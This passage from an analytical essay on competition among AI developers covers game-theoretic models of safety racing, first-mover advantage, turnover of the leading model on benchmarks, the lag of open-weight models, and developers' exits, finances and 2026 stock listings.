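The danger also grows if only one player comes to value the prize more. If α is 3 and one of two players values winning at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the chance of catastrophe rises from 6.7 to 23 per cent. The other player becomes just as reckless, even though its values have not changed, because holding back would no longer make it safer.

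Polborn also finds that two competitors are worse than three or more, as long as no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe. Here are the chances of catastrophe in the least dangerous equilibrium, again for π = 0.1.

| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

These figures fall more slowly than Polborn's formula suggests. For ten players and α = 30, the formula gives 21 per cent, but it only rules out a gain from becoming slightly more powerful. At that level, a player could become 10 per cent more powerful and raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 per cent, which would be worth the extra danger. The table uses Polborn's full condition, which rules out gains from large increases in power as well as small ones. Under that condition, extra competitors still help, but not much in a decisive contest.

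A player never gains by yielding in this model, because once one player is reckless, a second reckless player adds no danger. Similarly, a second bomb test would have added little danger if the first had left the atmosphere intact.

### More firms, and a prize not worth having

A year later, Polborn reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In this model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom.

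A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms stays below a critical level, which depends on conditions in the industry. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a catastrophe costs every firm 400, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent, the winner expects 85 − 60 = 25. If more competition raises the chance to 25 per cent, the winner expects 75 − 100 = −25. A firm that stays out while an equally dangerous rival wins expects −100, so it would still rather win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "suicide region" in which firms behave the same way.

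Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the cutoff they make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety, and above it they make AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore don't always favour restricting computing power, since fewer firms with more resources each may be safer than many firms with few resources.

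According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. This differs from Chicken, where a driver who expects the other to swerve does better by driving straight.

The models reach different conclusions about extra competitors because an extra competitor has a different effect in each. In Polborn's 2025 model, an extra player makes a small advantage less likely to beat everyone else. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team narrows the leader's likely advantage. In the 2026 model, having more firms changes how the industry spends its resources. AI developers probably experience all three effects, and no theoretical result establishes which is largest.

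### How decisive the race is

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize. The model follows three labs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

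Finishing early makes a lab more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the baseline, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 per cent of the time. Following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The results below show how that chance changes within the scenario, and are not forecasts.

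| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, speed twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Racing, baseline | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, speed half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Racing, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A lab decides whether to take another month by comparing the danger it avoids with what it loses by arriving later. With N labs, it accepts the delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

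Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how decisive an early finish is, and π is now the prize's share of the industry's value. In the baseline the threshold is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule it is only 0.25 per cent, because a delay that applies to every lab doesn't change who wins.

The first term of the formula is larger than r because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. This also raises the risk, so the share due to the prize depends on which of the two causes is removed first. If the prize's reward for speed is removed first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the difference between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the reward for speed then accounts for only 39 per cent of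 the difference. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent with a lower assumed risk of 25 per cent at full speed.

Gan also finds that safety rules reduce risk less than they seem to if the prize stays the same. If every lab had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The labs would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. For the same reason, the model predicts that September's White House accord, which covers audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

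In theory, the labs could remove the prize for finishing first by publishing every capability advance immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and labs choosing independently would slow to the pace the common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

In this model the total danger is the sum of the dangers each lab creates, which puts the game close to the border between Chicken and a Stag Hunt. The shared danger alone gives a lab no reason to speed up or slow down when a rival holds back, so its response depends on the prize. If one of N labs holds back slightly, its rivals slow down when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps even if it loses, and speed up when it is less. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is more than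 three times what a loser keeps. A smaller prize can therefore make labs respond as they would in Chicken, by speeding up when a rival holds back, although it makes the race as a whole less intense.

### A leader with something to lose

The competitors so far have mostly been equal, but Roussel and colleagues ask when two unequal states would support a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, described earlier, each state compares the cost of catastrophe, C, with two thresholds, one for a rival that pauses and one for a rival that races. Both thresholds are higher for a state that is more likely to lose when both states make the same choice, so a lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

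Their formulas give the following ranges for a winner-take-all race with the same numbers as before.

| Frontrunner's chance if both do the same | Both race | Both pause or both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4–3.6 | above 3.6 |

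Two equal states could agree on a moratorium once C reaches 2, but they would have to trust each other until C reached 8.9. If the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of finishing first, a joint pause requires a C of at least 3.6, because the laggard is more desperate. Above 3.6, however, the states don't need to trust each other, because the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard knows this and pauses too.

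Roussel and colleagues call the fourth column of the table "subversion". By racing against a paused frontrunner, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent when only the laggard races, compared with 15 per cent when both do. One state races and the other yields, as in Chicken, but here the stronger state yields. The laggard could not be persuaded to swap roles, and an early commitment by the frontrunner would not deter it.

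A smaller winner's advantage lowers all the thresholds. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, two equal states can agree to pause when C is above 0.8 instead of 1.6, and will pause without trust when it is above 5.9 instead of 8.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology also lowers the thresholds, because cutting corners then improves the chance of winning by less. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the first threshold for equal states from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 2.2.

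The researchers argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, governments and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence, which includes polls, open letters and the founding of safety institutes, supports the claim that many people now think C is higher, but it doesn't show how high governments think it is. The effect could also be canceled if estimates of the prize rise, since the model compares C with the value of a safe win.

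### Does a second racer add danger?

In most of these models, the danger depends on a single competitor. That competitor is the winner in Armstrong and colleagues and in Roussel and colleagues, the most reckless player in Polborn, and the firm with the most advanced technology in Fudenberg and Koh. That assumption is reasonable if the first very powerful system would prevent any later one, or if all developers use methods with the same flaw. A developer facing a reckless rival then has no safety reason to yield, and a big enough prize leads to a race that everybody regrets.

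The assumption is weaker if the loser can carry on. Roussel and colleagues list this among their model's limitations, since a state that came second might still build its own system. Dangers could also add up through misuse, because criminals who can't get help from one company's model may get it from another's. But in the extended RAND model, the race is a game of Chicken only if the second racer adds more danger than the first.

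A second developer could add to the danger by putting pressure on the first. A developer with a safe lead can spend months on testing, but one with a rival a few weeks behind may decide that it can't. If the rival's withdrawal would restore those months, withdrawing may prevent more danger than the rival's own system would have caused. This is most plausible with two competitors who can observe each other, since a third close behind would keep up the pressure.

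The pressure also depends on how much better it is to finish first than second. When the gap is small, a leader has little reason to hurry and a second racer adds little danger. As the gap grows, each developer becomes more tempted to race, and its presence makes the others more careless. The extended RAND model keeps c₁ and c₂ fixed while A rises. If c₂ rose too, it would take a larger prize to make both countries certain to race, and their racing would do more damage.

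## Whether the first developer to arrive keeps its lead

The models so far take the prize for finishing first as given, but in practice its size depends on whether the second developer can catch up. A second developer that builds an equally good system a few months later and wins back the customers may end up with nearly as much as the first. If it can never catch up, the first may take almost everything.

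Developers now compete to sell the best model, and the leader stays ahead until a rival releases a better one. Some people also expect a future threshold after which the leader's AI would improve so fast, or give the leader so much power, that no rival could catch up. There is plenty of evidence about leads in today's market, but it doesn't show what would happen after such a threshold.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They thought AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and they considered the case for a definite endpoint speculative. They added that the first-mover advantage in AI might be weak or absent, which would reduce the pressure to neglect safety.

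### What would make a lead last

Lieberman (2010), in the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, lists four conditions and argues that a pioneer needs at least one of them to keep its lead:

- It can keep its technology to itself, through patents or secrecy.
- It can acquire scarce resources before its rivals do.
- Its customers would find it costly to switch.
- Its product has network effects, meaning that each customer gains when more people use it.

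Secrecy is difficult in AI because researchers change employers and a rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Lieberman adds that rapid progress gives rivals more chances to overtake the pioneer.

A developer with many users also collects data on what people ask for and where its models fail. The data give it a lasting lead only if they improve its next model in ways that rivals can't match. Rivals can sometimes buy such data. SpaceX acquired the coding company Cursor and used its data to train Grok 4.5, which brought SpaceX back into the race, according to *The Warring States Period*, an essay for investors.

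The same essay argues that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations ties users to OpenAI. Such ties can help a developer that has fallen behind keep its customers if it catches up soon enough. Suppose that switching costs a business $20,000 and that a rival's better model would save it $8,000 a month. If the rival's lead will last a year, the model would save $96,000, and the business should switch. If the lead will last two months, the model would save only $16,000, and the business should stay.

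Network effects seem weaker in AI than in social media, since a person who asks a chatbot for help gains little directly from its other users. Network effects could become stronger if companies built their software around one developer's agents and needed those agents to work together.

Computing power is scarce, but a developer that lacks it can often rent it. *The Warring States Period* reports that SpaceX rented 220,000 chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and 110,000 to Alphabet for $920 million a month. One estimate published with the essay puts Alphabet's price at about four times that of a normal five-year contract. Scarcity made the chips expensive, but SpaceX's rivals still got them. Lieberman likewise finds that acquiring scarce resources first seldom brings a large advantage in practice.

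Chinese developers are more limited by computing capacity. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. American export controls help maintain that gap, so it is not due only to arriving first.

### What happened to earlier pioneers

*First Movers Advantages* (1988), a research review by Lieberman and Montgomery, popularized the term "first-mover advantage." It identified three main sources of advantage: technological leadership, early access to scarce assets, and switching costs. It also found serious faults in the evidence, as UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts. Many studies left out failed pioneers and counted later entrants as pioneers instead.

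Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to avoid this mistake by using books and articles written when each market was new. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and gave detailed results for 36 of the categories. Of those 36, 17 were fairly recent consumer products, 12 came from a magazine's list of long-lasting leaders, and seven had famous pioneers. If anything, this selection favoured pioneers.

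They compared market pioneers (the first firms to sell a product) with early leaders (the firms with the largest market share when sales began to grow).

| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers, but the gap was five years in markets that began after the Second World War. In these newer markets, the median pioneer led for five years. For example, Remington Rand sold the first mainframe computer in 1951, but IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

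Earlier studies had put pioneers' average market share at about 30 per cent. Including failed pioneers explains about half of the difference from that figure. Among pioneers that survived, the average was 19 per cent.

The comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to pioneers, because a firm counts as an early leader only after it has won a large share of the market. Golder and Tellis also measured market share, not profit, and they acknowledge that a pioneer might have earned a good return before it lost its lead. But William Boulding and Markus Christen studied profitability in 2003 and found that being first lowered profits on average over the long term, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

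ChatGPT was not the first chatbot, but it led when the market took off, so OpenAI looks more like an early leader than a pioneer. On these figures, that is encouraging for OpenAI, but rapid technical change may weaken its position. Pioneers of durable goods failed 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for other goods, and Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change. A later study, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that European pioneers of second-generation mobile networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

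A late entrant usually needs a better product, not just a cheaper copy. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) studied 13 drug brands in two categories and found that innovative late entrants could outgrow the pioneer and gain a lasting advantage.

Peter Golder and two colleagues followed 125 categories of consumer products from 1921 to 2010. Half of the leading brands lost their lead within 12 to 52 years, depending on the type of market and the period, and those that lost it almost never regained it, according to a summary by the Advertising Research Foundation. AI developers, by contrast, have lost and regained the top position within months.

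### How often the leader changes

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. After GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by July 2026, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

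These figures are for individual models, but a company can keep its lead by replacing its own model. In the scores that Epoch AI published in mid-2026, four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro) each set a new record between August 2025 and April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record for about three weeks during that period.

First place on the index changes hands often, but mostly among the same few companies. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 became the first Anthropic model to top the index in two years, ProPakistani reported. Epoch's mid-2026 scores put Fable 5 at 161.0 points and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide, so the two were too close to tell which was ahead. In November the top two models again came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

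### How far behind the followers are

Another way to measure a lead is by how long others take to match it. Analysts often compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service or its partners, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists several estimates. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another, from the UK government's AI institute.

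| What the test measures | Date of estimate | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capability (UK institute) | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

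Public tests may understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune their models to the public questions or even train on them by accident. *How far behind are open models?* estimates the lag at 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones.

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability, because it runs from the date when a closed model first reached the open model's level, and closed models may have improved a great deal since then. The four-month lag in May came with an average gap of 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar example on another index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached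 60.

If progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The cost of training the largest models also grows 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026), so a follower that wants to stay a few months behind must expect its own costs to rise at about that rate.

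### A model of catching up

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study when followers close the gap. In their model, each developer divides its spending among capabilities such as coding and maths, balancing its LLM's wins in head-to-head comparisons against the cost.

They prove that every gap eventually closes under two conditions. Extra spending must bring ever smaller improvements, and developers must improve enough where they are behind. Write g for the list of a developer's gaps to the leader and Δθ for the list of its improvements in one period. Taking all the developers together, the second condition is

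g · Δθ ≥ β × |g|², for some β greater than zero.

For a single gap, this means the follower improves by at least a fraction β of the gap. The proof is that every developer's improvements shrink towards zero because spending has diminishing returns. These improvements can't be much smaller than the gaps, so the gaps must shrink towards zero too.

The three researchers then look for this pattern on LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. A developer that was 10 points further behind in a category gained 4.8 points more there with its next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth fell by 53 per cent, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the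 leader rose 2.4-fold, so the gaps did not shrink only because some companies released many models.

Catching up in this way may not eliminate a lead. If a follower closes 48 per cent of its gap with each release, and the leader gains 20 points between releases, the gap settles at 20/0.48, or about 42 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, the leader would win 56 per cent of comparisons and stay in first place.

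Part of the narrowing may also come from the voters, who may find it hard to tell which model is best once several answer ordinary questions well, even if one is far better at research. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show that competition on leaderboards caused the convergence.

They also find that developers keep different strengths. Google's and Meta's models, for example, do relatively well in creative writing and relatively badly in coding and maths, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's show a different pattern. A developer that loses the overall lead may therefore still have the best product for some customers, which raises the payoff for coming second.

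### Prices and customers

A developer earns more from its lead if it can charge high prices until rivals arrive. Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls by 57 per cent in four months, roughly the time open-weight models take to reach that level. Estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about threefold a year on one set of maths problems to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

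Epoch AI attributes falling prices to both competition and efficiency. Competition reduces the leader's profit, but efficiency may not, because it also lowers the leader's costs. The leader can also charge more for its newest model while the price of its older ones collapses. We would need data on profit margins to tell how much of the leader's profit is lost to competition from followers.

Customers have moved between developers quickly. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025. Google then took some of its consumer market, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, after Anthropic's coding tool became popular. Business customers told Axios they were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could switch. When switching is this easy, even a lead of a few weeks can win customers.

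Some tasks no longer need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the newest open-weight models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had produced Anthropic's rapid growth.

Usage is also spreading across more developers on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. Raman and colleagues measure this by the effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, they count as 1.9. The effective number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. But people who use OpenRouter have already chosen to make switching easy, so the whole market has probably changed less.

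### If the leader pulls away

All this evidence comes from a period when people still did much of the work of improving AI. If AI did nearly all of it, the developer with the best model would have the best help in building the next one, so its lead could grow.

If the leader is four months ahead when its AI makes research ten times as fast, then before its rival reaches the same point, it makes as much progress as it used to make in 40 months. Both then work at the faster speed, and the leader is still four months ahead. But at the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, four months of progress was about 5 points, and 40 months of progress is about 47. The leader's advantage is now larger than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

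Faster research lets the leader do far more with the same head start, though it does not by itself lengthen the lead in months. The lead would also lengthen if the leader used its new income to buy most of the available computing power. *The Warring States Period* predicts that money and talent will move to the first company with convincing evidence of self-improving AI. The lead would shrink if the rival copied the leader's discoveries, or if research hit a limit that more speed could not overcome. The proof by Raman and colleagues does not cover this speedup in research, because it assumes that further spending brings ever smaller improvements.

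Amodei argued in September that AI had already begun to speed up its own development. In October, Owen and Bye of Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research. These views are compatible, since AI can make researchers faster long before it replaces them.

A lead would bring decisive strategic power only if the leader turned its better AI into military, economic or political power before its rivals caught up or a government stopped it or took control of its work. Building factories and weapons and running experiments takes time, even with excellent designs. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho argue that people who predict rapid transformation often neglect how hard the physical technology would be to build, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Power over computer networks might need much less construction, so a leader could perhaps gain it within a few months.

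A lead could also become permanent without any sudden threshold. Askell and colleagues cite research in which perpetual races tend to produce one entrenched leader. Such an outcome would ease the pressure to cut corners, as in the earlier models of safety, but it would also concentrate power in one company.

### Evidence that would show a lasting lead

Some observations would suggest that the leader was becoming impossible to catch:

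- Its lead over the nearest rival grows in months, on private tests, with each new generation of models.
- Teams that use its newest model make much faster research progress than similar teams with last year's model, and rivals cannot get equivalent help.
- Companies that have fallen a generation behind spend as much as the leader and still do not return to the frontier.
- Customers stay with the leader at high prices after rivals offer something just as good.

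Seven-week leads on a public index and the recoveries of Meta and SpaceX are evidence against a lasting lead in today's market, although neither company had regained first place by mid-2026. But public rankings would not show a lead in models that a developer kept for its own research. Embedded evaluators could compare those models with the released ones and check whether the gap was growing. The best evidence against a lasting lead would be a follower catching up after AI had begun doing most of the leader's research.

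## Which AI developers have stayed and which have left

A follower can catch up with the leader only if it can afford to keep trying. Between 2023 and December 2026, several smaller developers stopped building frontier models, but the five largest American ones all stayed in the race. In July 2026, *The Warring States Period* counted ten large developers worldwide: OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX in the United States, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, and Mistral in France.

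### The developers that left

Three well-known start-ups dropped out of the race within five months of each other in 2024. Each time, a much larger company hired the start-up's leaders and paid to license its technology, while the rest of the start-up carried on as a smaller business.

Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, had raised about $1.5 billion. In March 2024 it released a model that it considered nearly as good as OpenAI's GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, its chief executive and most of its staff moved to Microsoft. Inflection had a competitive model but little revenue to pay for the next one. Adept, which was developing AI agents that could operate office software, said that training its own models would have meant spending much of its time on fundraising. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, decided to rely more on other companies' models.

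| Developer | Date | What happened | What the owners recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft hired most of the staff and paid about $650 million | Slightly more than they had invested |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon hired its leaders and paid about $330 million | Roughly what they had invested |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google hired its founders and paid about $2.7 billion | About 2.5 times the company's 2023 valuation |
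| 01.AI | Early 2025 | Stopped training very large models | Kept a company that sells applications |
| xAI | February 2026 | Merged with SpaceX and stayed in the race | Shares in SpaceX |
| Aleph Alpha | April 2026 | Agreed to merge with Cohere, after leaving the race in 2024 | A leading backer promised more money |

(The sums for the three deals of 2024 come from press reports.)

In the simplest game of Chicken, a firm that leaves gets nothing. The owners of these three start-ups got their money back because larger rivals wanted the researchers. This made leaving much more attractive than in the basic model, so the exits are weak evidence of how the owners would have behaved if nobody had offered to pay them.

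Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, took longer to leave. In September 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that "having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model", according to *The AI Middle Gets Crushed*. The company switched to software that runs other developers' models. By mid-2025 Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl, had brought in new managers. Andrulis had left by October, and the company cut jobs in early 2026.

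In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and the Canadian developer Cohere announced a merger. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* calls the deal a takeover and puts the combined company's value at about $20 billion. Schwarz promised the combined company $600 million. The companies hope to sell to governments and regulated businesses that want full control of their data. Fortune (2026) describes the deal as part of a wider effort by "middle powers" to build alternatives to American and Chinese AI.

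That is a smaller market than the one OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for, but Cohere could hardly have afforded to compete with them there. It had raised about $1.6 billion since 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026). The four largest cloud companies together planned to spend more than that per day, on average, in 2026.

Elon Musk's xAI stayed in the race by merging with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The merger gave xAI access to SpaceX's capital, as Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) points out. For a while xAI still seemed to be retreating, because its older Grok models were no longer competitive and SpaceX rented the spare chips to Anthropic and Alphabet. But at the agreed monthly rates, the two leases bring in about $26 billion a year. SpaceX can spend that money on training new models, so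 a developer that rents out its chips may be raising money for another attempt.

A rich company can also decline to race. In January 2026 Apple announced that it would base the next generation of its own models on Google's Gemini. Apple could have paid for a frontier programme, so it does not fit the claim that every company must race whatever its rivals do. It had never led in AI, so it stayed out of the race rather than leaving it. Apple sells phones, and its customers can use a good model whoever trained it. Falling behind in AI has not visibly hurt the company so far. In November it was still the most valuable in the world, at $5.1 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

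### What it costs to stay

In 2025 Goldman Sachs projected that eight large technology companies would invest more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure that year. For 2026, four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) planned capital spending of $720–740 billion. These companies can pay for much of this with income from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot, and their finances have diverged.

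| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About $35 billion in the whole of 2026 |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Long-term commitments | $895 billion (September 2026) | More than $1.4 trillion (February 2026) |
| Latest fundraising | $81 billion from its stock-market listing | $11 billion of a planned $20 billion |

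Anthropic's figures come mostly from its amended prospectus. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, but that growth on the previous quarter slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed this mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing power bought under long-term ones. Without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

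Competition is probably costing the company money too, since price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the two quarters. But the company would be profitable without a charitable gift, so it is not yet suffering the heavy losses of a war of attrition.

The greater danger is Anthropic's spending commitments, which equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can meet them only by growing much more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated payments for computing power. At the end of September, before its listing, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

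OpenAI has published less, and most of its recent figures reached the press through the *Financial Times*. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) summarises that reporting. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, but demand fell short and it cut the target to $20 billion. Investors complained about how fast the company was spending and how little of its accounts they could see. OpenAI had also told them in September that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given a month before.

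By early December OpenAI had secured about $11 billion of the $20 billion it sought (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). At the latest rate of loss, that would last less than eleven weeks, and the full $20 billion would last about nineteen. OpenAI's actual position is better, because it has money from earlier rounds and some of the loss consists of shares it gave to employees. It expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027 (杨, 2026, *消息称 OpenAI 新一轮融资遇阻，已调整为以 1.25 万亿美元估值筹集 200 亿美元* ["OpenAI's latest funding round reportedly runs into obstacles"]). If it does, the losses may turn out to be an investment, but if growth slows as Anthropic's has, OpenAI will need outside money for longer.

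### The listings of 2026

Four of the ten large developers named above first sold shares to the public in 2026, and a fifth postponed its plans.

Zhipu and MiniMax went public first, early in the year. SpaceX followed in June and raised about $75 billion, a record at the time. Anthropic broke that record on 19 November by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion investors had first expected, but the shares closed 17 per cent higher on their first day. OpenAI has moved its listing to the first half of 2027.

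SpaceX is mainly a space business, and its investors are buying an AI developer only as part of it. The new money matters to the race because it affects how long each company can continue. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". This fits a war of attrition, in which a company is less likely to outlast a competitor with new reserves. Another, simpler explanation is that shares in AI companies were falling generally when OpenAI asked for money, partly because investors feared new regulation after the midterm elections. OpenAI might have struggled even if Anthropic had not listed.

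### Why exit comes late

Rich parents and shared suppliers both help developers stay in the race after they have fallen behind.

Meta's Llama models fell behind those of the leading developers. Mark Zuckerberg responded by hiring researchers on enormous salaries and buying stakes in other AI companies, and Meta returned with a competitive model in July 2026. A start-up with the same results would probably have run out of money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that their wealth lets them absorb short-term losses and gain in the long run. Meta may therefore have stayed because racing is its best reply whatever its rivals do, or only because it can postpone a decision about leaving that a poorer company would have to make now.

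Suppliers have their own reasons to keep developers in business. Google and Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, account for nearly a third of Anthropic's commitments, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026). Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX each have contracts with Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Suppose Google earns $12 billion a year by renting computing power to Anthropic but, as a rival, would earn an extra $10 billion a year from Anthropic's customers if Anthropic closed. Google would then gain $10 billion a year from the closure if it quickly found another tenant, but lose $2 billion a year if the capacity stood empty. Google might therefore welcome Anthropic's exit during a shortage of computing power, but it would prefer to keep Anthropic in business during a glut, when exits would do most to restore the industry's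 profits.

Some suppliers also invest in the developers that buy from them. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in AI, compares this with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent billions to their customers. The customers used the loans to buy equipment they would not otherwise have bought, and when they failed, the loans became bad debts. Such financing can keep a weak competitor in the market longer, but the supplier loses money if the competitor fails anyway.

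The paper also argues that accounting rules hide some of the losses. It estimates that AI chips are useful for one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six. Suppose a chip costs 60 and brings in 15 a year after running costs. If the company spreads the cost over six years, the chip appears to cost 10 a year and earn a profit of 5. If the chip lasts only three years, it costs 20 a year and loses 5. The consultancy Bain estimated that by 2030 AI firms would fall about $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need to pay for their investment. The paper raises this to more than $1.5 trillion by assuming that chips have shorter lives.

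Investors who look at cash flow would not be misled for long, because the company spends the cash when it buys the chip. Old chips may also earn money for longer than the paper assumes while computing power is scarce. The paper also predicted that models would stop improving much, but this has not happened. If better models still require more computing power, a company that stops replacing its chips will fall behind sooner than the paper's favoured scenario implies.

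### Two contests for Pentagon contracts

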